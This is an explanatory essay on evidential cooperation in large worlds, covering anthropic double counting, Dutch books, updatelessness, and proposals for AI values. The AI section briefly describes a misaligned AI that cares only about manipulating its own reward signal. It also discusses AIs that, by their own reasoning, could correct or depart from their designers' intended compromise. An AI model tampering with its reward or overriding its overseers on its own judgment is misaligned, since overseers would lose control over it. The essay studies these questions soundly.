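The error can occur even when every possible world has the same number of observers. In Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts*, you are 50% confident of a mathematical statement, and then a calculator that errs 1% of the time outputs "true". Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet has an expected loss of about $9. But suppose a huge universe contains N copies of you, each consulting their own calculator, and you care about everyone's winnings equally. If the statement is true, 0.99N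 copies saw the same answer as you and bet as you do. If it is false, only 0.01N did. You therefore calculate 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, a gain of about $0.88N, and accept. You have used the calculator's reliability twice, first to form your belief and again to count the copies who bet with you. Supporters of ECL also assume a large universe, correlated choices and impartial values, so they cannot dismiss this case as exotic.

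*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* gives a more extreme case. A woman who cares only about how much a charity receives can buy a $10 ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She arranges for someone to make 1,000 copies of her, all with her present evidence, if the ticket wins. Under SIA, winning has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01, against 0.99 for losing. She is therefore 91% confident of winning and values the ticket at $91, although its expected payout is $1. Finnveden describes such mistakes as avoidable accounting errors. One reply blames EDT rather than SIA, because an evidential decision theorist picks whichever act would be the best news, and suggests a theory such as timeless decision theory instead.

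### Which combinations avoid the losses

Beauty avoids Briggs's trap if she counts the extra awakening only once. A thirder who follows CDT counts it in her credence and then ignores what she does on the other day, while a halfer who follows EDT counts it only in the payoff. As Armstrong notes, an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA therefore generally acts like a causal decision theorist who uses SIA.

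Vincent Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest expected payoff, as judged before the experiment, in games where the payoffs from separate choices add up. A halfer who follows CDT does worse because she doesn't count the extra awakening. If she bets $15 on tails at even odds on Sunday and $10 on heads at even odds each time she wakes, she regards every bet as fair but loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer answer, replies that CDT is the wrong decision theory for this problem.

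DiGiovanni cites two results on EDT from a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. Under certain conditions, EDT with minimal-class SSA yields the policy that is best according to the prior, but EDT with maximal-class SSA is open to a Dutch book of its own. The two versions of SSA differ when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Under the maximal version, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, because today was certain to be Monday if the coin landed heads but had only an even chance of being Monday if it landed tails. Under the minimal version, her credence stays at 1/2, so people who hold this version are called *double halfers*. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies the same two pairings, CDT with a generalised thirder rule and EDT with a generalised double-halfer rule.

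A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA avoids the losses but has no reason to help a distant civilisation, so supporters of ECL who want the same protection need EDT and SSA with a minimal reference class. That combination avoids the losses only if the agents who act as I do are exactly those who share my evidence, and if I care about their payoffs as much as my own. ECL violates the first condition because its purpose is cooperation with agents whose evidence differs from ours.

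Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) shows how such agents can then be led into a sure loss. Two coin tosses determine whether there is only a white room (probability 1/4), only a black room (1/4) or both (1/2). A different Beauty wakes in each room that exists, and the two share a bank account. A Beauty who wakes in the white room rules out the world with only a black room, as even minimal-class SSA requires, and now assigns probability 2/3 to both rooms existing. Suppose she can take a bet that wins $1 if both exist and loses $3 otherwise. She assumes that the other Beauty, who is in a mirror-image situation, would make the same choice, so she expects (2/3) × $2 − (1/3) × $3, a gain of 33 cents. Before the tosses, the policy of accepting had an expected value of (1/2) × $2 − (1/2) × $3, a loss of 50 cents. These stakes are only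 illustrative, but adding a fair bet before the tosses could make the loss certain.

### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni thinks that someone can reasonably combine EDT with SIA or maximal-class SSA. If Beauty can make a binding commitment on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, sees that Briggs's two bets lose money together, and commits to refusing the waking bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is more likely, and DiGiovanni sees no mistake in her betting on that belief. The guaranteed loss comes from taking both bets, and she never had the chance to decide on them together.

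He also objects to choosing beliefs because of the bets they lead to. Double counting arises only for someone who follows EDT and cares about others in her position. If she stopped updating to avoid it, her confidence that the coin landed tails would depend on her decision theory and on how altruistic she was, and she would have to revise it whenever she changed her mind about either.

Refusing to update can also lose you money when correlations are weak. In a case that DiGiovanni adapts from Carlsmith, ten people stand in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, God gives a red jacket to one of them, chosen at random. If it lands tails, all ten get one. Suppose anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If everyone accepts, each person's expected result beforehand is 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, a loss of 25 cents. You find that you have a red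 jacket, do not update on it, and think that your accepting makes each of the others only 20% likelier to accept. You accept, because the $5 win on heads exceeds the loss you calculate on tails, $1 + 9 × 0.2 × $1 = $2.80. This is a mistake because your credence ignores the fact that more people get jackets on tails, and your payoff calculation includes only a fraction of the others' losses. Correlations of 1% or less, as in ECL, would make this error larger.

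These replies make a good case that we should not infer our beliefs from our bets. They are less useful to someone who wants to cooperate with distant civilisations on Oesterheld's terms, because Oesterheld asks cooperators to judge a policy as they would have before learning their situation. The plan that loses $4.70 is a bad one when judged that way.

### Acting on the prior

An updateless agent decides by her prior, so the credence she would reach by updating does not affect her choice. In the example with ten observers, she calculates −0.65 and declines to cooperate, whether she accepts SIA or either version of SSA. If her prior for the large world were 0.05%, she would calculate about +0.75 and cooperate, even if updating on maximal-class SSA would make her almost certain that the large world did not exist.

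This escape is complete only if her prior does not already take her own existence into account. Oesterheld justifies updatelessness by precommitment, which covers information that one has not yet received. He mentions arguments that would extend it to information already received, but considers them less well established. As DiGiovanni says in reply to a commenter, someone who becomes updateless today starts from the beliefs she has today. If she has already applied SIA to her existence, she starts with a credence of 0.1% in the large world, and she cooperates.

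Finnveden, who is sympathetic to EDT, doubts that he has a usable prior. He can say what he now believes, but any full set of prior beliefs reconstructed from his answers would contain contradictions. Removing these contradictions takes reasoning, and updating on a new proof can lead to double counting, much as updating on an observation does. He has no solution to this problem.

Armstrong avoids anthropic probabilities and asks only what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about total winnings, the policy of paying £x is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to 67p, as if she were a thirder. If she cares about the average winnings of her waking selves, the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should pay only up to 50p, like a halfer. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for tails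 and differ only in her values. If the average also covers a large population outside the experiment, her limit rises towards 67p.

In ECL too, a difference in values can affect a decision in the same way as a difference in anthropic beliefs. An average utilitarian divides the large world's gain by its population, which has the same effect on her decision as using SSA with the maximal reference class would if nobody else in that world had our evidence. People who disagree about the anthropic rule may therefore be disagreeing partly about whether benefits to many agents add up.

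Armstrong extends this to agents who are not identical by introducing *self-confirming linkings*, which are beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. For example, two identical agents who both believe they will decide alike will do so. The belief that they will decide differently is not self-confirming, because both would reason from it in the same way and decide alike. An agent who follows Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. Armstrong notes that agents with different interests must also agree on how to divide the gains, but leaves that problem aside. His theory can still give answers in some infinite worlds where SIA and SSA fail, for instance when utilities are bounded.

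### What agents lose by learning their position

Information about one's position can also undermine cooperation without changing anyone's beliefs about the size of the world. Oesterheld summarizes this as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", and the postal worker's predictions in the donation game had this effect.

In his *remote-controlled cake maker* example, learning about the environment does similar harm. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each of them will get two buttons for a distant machine and can press only one. The machine makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent.

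Today their positions are symmetrical, so they agree to maximise the plain sum of their utilities. Tomorrow they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under the agreement, agent 1 sends her share to agent 2 and he keeps his own, so he gets 2.2 portions and she gets none. Without the agreement, she would have had one portion. She now has reason to prefer a compromise utility function that counts her utility double. Under that function, each sends cake to the other and both receive 1.2 portions.

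A portion of vanilla is worth 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and a portion of strawberry is worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. When both flavours are equally likely, each agent's expected utility today is 2.2 if they keep the original weights, 1.8 if they change the weights once they know the flavour, and 1.5 if they don't cooperate. Both should therefore commit today to the original weights, even though one of them will regret it once they know the flavour.

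Oesterheld doubts that anything we learn will shift the weights much in practice. To know that a compromise was bad for our values, we would need to know reliably what cooperators can do throughout the multiverse, since losses here may come with gains elsewhere. But if some information would shift the weights, he wants cooperators to become updateless before they learn it. His case for these weights therefore assumes updatelessness. His account of superrationality, however, is neutral among the non-causal decision theories and does not depend on any of the three anthropic rules.

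Oesterheld also leaves open how much the cooperators should pretend not to know. He supports equal weights by citing Harsanyi's *original position*, in which people do not yet know where in the multiverse they will be or what resources they will have. Yet he rejects a compromise that gives a beggar's and a millionaire's preferences equal weight, because the millionaire would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little back. She might well have accepted those terms in the original position, before she knew she was rich. Oesterheld suggests that gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes, but cooperators can insist on that only if they already know what they own.

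## What it would mean for the values of AI systems, and why critics doubt it

A later civilisation would be better placed than ours to act on ECL. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* expects such a civilisation to know far more about what distant agents value and to face immediate decisions about how to use large parts of the universe. AI may make many of those decisions, so Oesterheld asks what kind of AI a cooperator should want people to build.

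### Oesterheld's proposals

Most work on AI safety aims at *alignment*, getting an AI to pursue what people want. Oesterheld thinks this already helps distant cooperators to the extent that human values resemble theirs, but the two may not be very similar. He imagines a civilisation of billions of happy, artistic aliens who each year enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures. Many humans who care about remote aliens at all would think badly of that civilisation, and distant cooperators may think badly of ours if it goes on mistreating animals.

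One remedy is to give the AI the compromise utility function directly. Its designers could do this without listing alien values, by instructing it to find the superrational cooperators in its model of the world, work out their goals and combine them. Oesterheld guesses that this is about as hard to specify as the same instruction applied to humans, but he doubts that most people would agree to it. And if ECL is wrong, the AI would use our resources for alien goals and we would get nothing in return.

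He prefers an AI that arrives at the compromise by its own reasoning. Such an AI could correct us if we have misjudged what the compromise should be, and it could stop compromising if it discovered that there are no other agents. It would need the right decision theory, which might result from choices about its design even if nobody wrote the theory into its code. He thinks research on this could be among the most effective things altruists can do. The AI would also need an anthropic rule that fits its decision theory, because an AI that combined EDT with SIA could double count, as Beauty did.

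An AI of this kind could correct our mistakes about the compromise but perhaps not those about decision theory. A reader of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* therefore suggests making AIs good at philosophy in general and letting them settle decision theory before they make any highly consequential choice. One FAQ author largely agrees.

Oesterheld argues that an AI's starting values matter even if every such AI ends up maximising the same compromise, because those values help determine the compromise. Suppose 1,000 equally powerful civilisations each build one AI. Without ECL, each civilisation determines all of one AI's goals, whereas with ECL it determines a thousandth of the goals of all 1,000 AIs. Its total influence is the same, and ECL adds gains from trade. He admits, though, to an intuition that giving an AI our values only moves power from one cooperator to another.

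Finnveden's analysis of rival factions gives that intuition some support. Suppose the supporters of value system A can spend their money on getting A adopted in place of B, or on preventing a disaster that both sides fear. Elsewhere, supporters of B probably face the same choice with the roles reversed. If A's supporters here work on preventing the disaster, that is evidence that B's supporters elsewhere do too. A then loses some influence here but gains some elsewhere, and the disaster becomes less likely in both places. Finnveden doubts that this matters much in practice, because the contests that might shape the future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, are not mainly about values of this kind.

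Because attempts to give an AI human values may fail, Oesterheld suggests backup values that lend themselves to compromise, which Nick Bostrom calls "porous". The paperclip queen and the staple king had nothing to trade because each valued every ton of steel equally. If the queen cared much less about paperclips after the first fifty tons, she could use the other fifty for someone else and lose little. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* suggests at least avoiding spiteful values and an unwillingness to compromise.

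A related aim is to prevent outcomes that almost everyone dislikes, such as war and premature death. Finnveden gives an example of how ECL could favour this. If ten times as many agents share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but they correlate with you half as strongly on average, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable. Oesterheld thinks this kind of fail-safe AI is worth investigating but unlikely to be a top priority, partly because concrete work on it has proved difficult.

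### Cooperating with distant AIs

Other civilisations may build AIs too, and some will fail to give them the values they intended. We have reason to help those AIs only if our choices and theirs are correlated. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld notes that AI minds are designed, so they may resemble ours less than evolved alien minds do. A superintelligent AI may also know in detail how beings like us behave, in which case its own choice gives it no further evidence about ours. He replies that it will probably think about superrationality before it has worked out how many humans cooperate, and that it should at that point commit to cooperating. But an AI trained on its makers' writings, as present language models are, may learn about superrationality and human cooperation at the same time.

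A one-way connection would not be enough. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers a circle in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. It argues that Alice should help Charlie, whose choice is evidence about hers. Bob, following the same rule, helps Alice, so each of them gains by cooperating. Applied to AIs, the rule implies that we should help those whose choices are evidence about ours, which excludes an AI that already knows what we do.

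Oesterheld still concludes that we should try to cooperate with AIs, though it is harder to say what they would want from us. He expects their values to reflect partly what their makers wanted and partly how the makers failed to achieve it, for example by giving the AI a simple approximation of a complicated goal. Some failures would leave nothing to trade, as with an AI that cares only about manipulating its own reward signal and so doesn't care what happens in our part of the universe.

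Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens. He does not think ECL makes alignment significantly less important. It might be worth building AIs so that, if they turn out misaligned, they have values or inclinations that distant misaligned AIs would welcome, but he finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would harm. A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might also treat humans better, perhaps leaving us a solar system to live in. It would have a reason to do so only if some distant agents specifically wanted civilisations like ours preserved, and preferred this to other uses of the same resources.

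In his main estimate, he guesses that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to get misaligned AIs to treat civilisations of evolved aliens well. The multiplier depends heavily on how much we would care about those civilisations anyway. If we already gave their values a tenth of the weight of our own and ECL added another tenth, the value of this work would double. If we had given them only a fiftieth and ECL added the same tenth, it would rise sixfold. A high multiplier may therefore mean only that the work was worth little without ECL.

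### Do correlated agents share our values?

Critics mainly doubt that a cooperator can know what her correlated agents want.

Critics argue that a shared decision theory is not enough to make two agents' decisions correlate. The agents must also weigh evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence, or they will reach different conclusions about whether to cooperate. Even the same person may respond differently to an argument depending on her mood or who presents it. If her decisions before and after lunch are only loosely correlated, the correlation between her decision and an alien's is presumably far weaker.

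When two agents' decisions correlate, critics think the likely reason is a shared background, such as similar genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor. Background also shapes values, so a person's correlated agents are an unrepresentative sample of all cooperators. Most of them share her values, and she can't predict what the others want without simulating their histories in impossible detail. Unless someone finds an easier way to learn what they want, she does better to pursue her own goals.

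DiGiovanni likewise argues that ECL might not guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably wouldn't guide those of advanced superintelligences either. His suspicion that shared values strengthen correlations fits an evidential way of deciding that he describes in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*. There, the agent asks what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X, given everything else she knows, including her own reasoning. If her values are part of that process, an agent with other values goes through a different process, even if both end up sending C.

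The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks, because animals on Earth share ancestors, while a civilisation in a distant galaxy shares none with us. Unless we count other Everett branches, any resemblance between its values or reasoning and ours comes from convergence.

For simplicity, the critics' argument also treats correlation as all or nothing, but ECL can work with many weak correlations. Suppose there are a trillion distant agents, a tenth of whom share our values. A hundred of these are near copies who do exactly what we do. Everyone else is 0.0001 percentage points more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we can expect about 900,000 extra cooperators with other values and 100,100 with ours. In the earlier example, each extra cooperator with other values added 0.5 units for us, and each one with our values gave up 1. Our values therefore gain 450,000 units and lose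 about 100,000, almost none of it from the near copies. But if all the other agents who share our values correlated with us five times as strongly, the loss would be about 500,000 and we should not cooperate.

The dispute therefore depends on the ratio between the two correlations, as did the question of how large the world must be. Oesterheld's argument that values vary independently of decision theory shows that agents with other values can reason as we do about cooperating, but not how much weaker our correlation with them becomes as their values diverge from ours.

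Finnveden tries to judge how much an altruist's decision is evidence about people with different values. He considers two groups, those who mainly want to bring about good futures and those who mainly want to prevent suffering. The argument for cooperating is almost the same for both groups, and people in both have thought about ECL in similar ways. On the other hand, most of what we know about how readily people act on such arguments comes from watching other people, so an altruist's own decision may add evidence mainly about agents who are especially like them, and sharing their values may be part of being like them. Weighing both considerations, Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his.

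In the example of a trillion agents, a ratio of exactly 10% would mean that each cooperator with other values had to add more than 1.1 units for every unit that a cooperator with our values gave up. If the correlations were equal, 0.11 units would be enough. With a 10% ratio, cooperation would be worthwhile only where a small sacrifice does others a lot of good, and these are the opportunities Finnveden recommends taking. But his figure is a guess about humans, and the ratio for aliens or AIs could well be lower.

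Even if the ratio were favourable, we would still not know what the others want. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* recommends leaving the details to the future and, for now, choosing actions that a broad range of agents would probably welcome and that sacrifice little of what we value. This is a reasonable response to ignorance, but we often already had good reason to take such actions.

### Committing to a compromise in the abstract

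Differences in agents' options are another obstacle. The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that this problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, but suggests it might be avoided by making the relevant choice more abstract. An agent could commit to doing her best, from now on, for the combined values of the agents she cooperates with. If that commitment is possible, occurs naturally to many kinds of agent, and looks similar to all of them, it doesn't matter that one later has spare energy and another spare time. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* likewise counts thinking a certain thought, or deciding by a certain method, as an action that agents in different situations can share.

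A commenter on the FAQ calls this assumption a huge crux and doubts that people can make the commitment. Suppose I resolve today to help a broad range of values, and in ten years I can fund a project that helps others but sets back my own goals somewhat. If I decide afresh then, my choice is evidence about others who face a similar concrete decision, but it may not be evidence about whether anyone makes the abstract commitment. I could try to change myself today, perhaps by spending time among people with other values. But the more specific my plan, the fewer agents face the same choice, and I might permanently change my values because of an argument I later reject. An ideal agent could adopt new values on the condition that they lapse if the argument for them turns out to be confused, but people cannot.

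An AI might be able to do this if it or its makers could build the condition into its code. The FAQ also describes a serious attempt to build cooperative AI as itself cooperative, because every civilisation that makes the attempt benefits from those that succeed. Such an attempt is a better candidate for a shared commitment than a person's private resolution. But the people who build AI must still choose particular goals and training methods, so they face much the same problem as the commenter.

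### Correlations as personal judgements

Nobody can observe how often distant agents cooperate, so nobody can measure these correlations. But EDT uses the agent's own *conditional credences*, meaning how likely she thinks others are to cooperate if she does and if she doesn't, and does not require measured frequencies. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed on this distinction between credences and frequencies, which he uses to defend EDT in medical cases such as the chewing gum case.

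The same feature that helps EDT with the chewing gum problem makes ECL harder to apply. One well-informed person may think that agents with other values correlate with her half as strongly as those who share her values, while another may think they correlate only 1% as strongly, and no observation will show either of them to be wrong. Some credences are still plainly unreasonable, such as thinking that an exact copy's choice is independent of one's own. But it gets harder to tell which credences are unreasonable as the agents become less alike.

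DiGiovanni argues in his shortform that a person can have good reasons to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In ECL, someone might think the ratio lies anywhere between 1% and 50%. In the earlier example with a very large world, cooperation is worthwhile only if the ratio is above two-ninths, or about 22%. Since that threshold falls within the range, EDT would give no definite answer, and a larger world would not change this.

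### Which AI proposals survive the criticism

If the critics are right, giving an AI the compromise utility function would be the worst of Oesterheld's options, because it would serve strangers whose choices are almost uncorrelated with ours. We would also have little reason to favour the values of distant misaligned AIs.

An AI that works out the compromise for itself is safer. If it found that nearly all the agents correlated with it shared its values, it could carry on as before. But the benefit might then be small, and the FAQ acknowledges that efforts to make AIs engage in ECL could reduce the chance of aligning them. It sees a case for acting soon mainly if what we do now could change the conclusions that later people and AIs reach about decision theory. Finnveden adds that early systems could make unwise commitments, or learn facts that remove their reasons to cooperate, and that it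 might be better to keep them from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

If ECL is wrong, the proposals to avoid spite and to favour porous values are the best supported, because a willingness to compromise is also useful for ordinary causal reasons. An AI may share the Earth with people whose goals differ from its own, and it may one day meet aliens in space. Finnveden's multiplier of 1.5 to 10 would no longer apply, so this work would have only the value we saw in it without ECL.

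One of the FAQ's authors suggests using benchmarks to study how models' views on decision theory and their behaviour change under different conditions, and whether their competence in it grows with model size as fast as their other abilities do. Such tests could show whether a model takes one box in Newcomb's problem and acts consistently with the theory it endorses, but not how strongly its choices correlate with those of an alien or a distant AI. Language models learn from human writing, including writing about Newcomb's problem, so critics can attribute any agreement between models and humans to that training.

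Supporters have made rough estimates of ECL's importance. Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL would benefit his values as much as giving the correlated agents who share them 1.5 to 5 times the resources. Paul Christiano guessed that learning all the answers relevant to ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as learning all the answers relevant to alignment. He based this on two guesses of 20%, and later said both were too low. These figures are personal judgements, and they depend on our choices being substantial evidence about agents with other values, which the critics deny.

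The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the research on ECL took place, states that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities" but does not reject the argument. DiGiovanni, a researcher there, thinks his criticism "basically holds up" but does not consider it very important compared with other things people could be thinking about.
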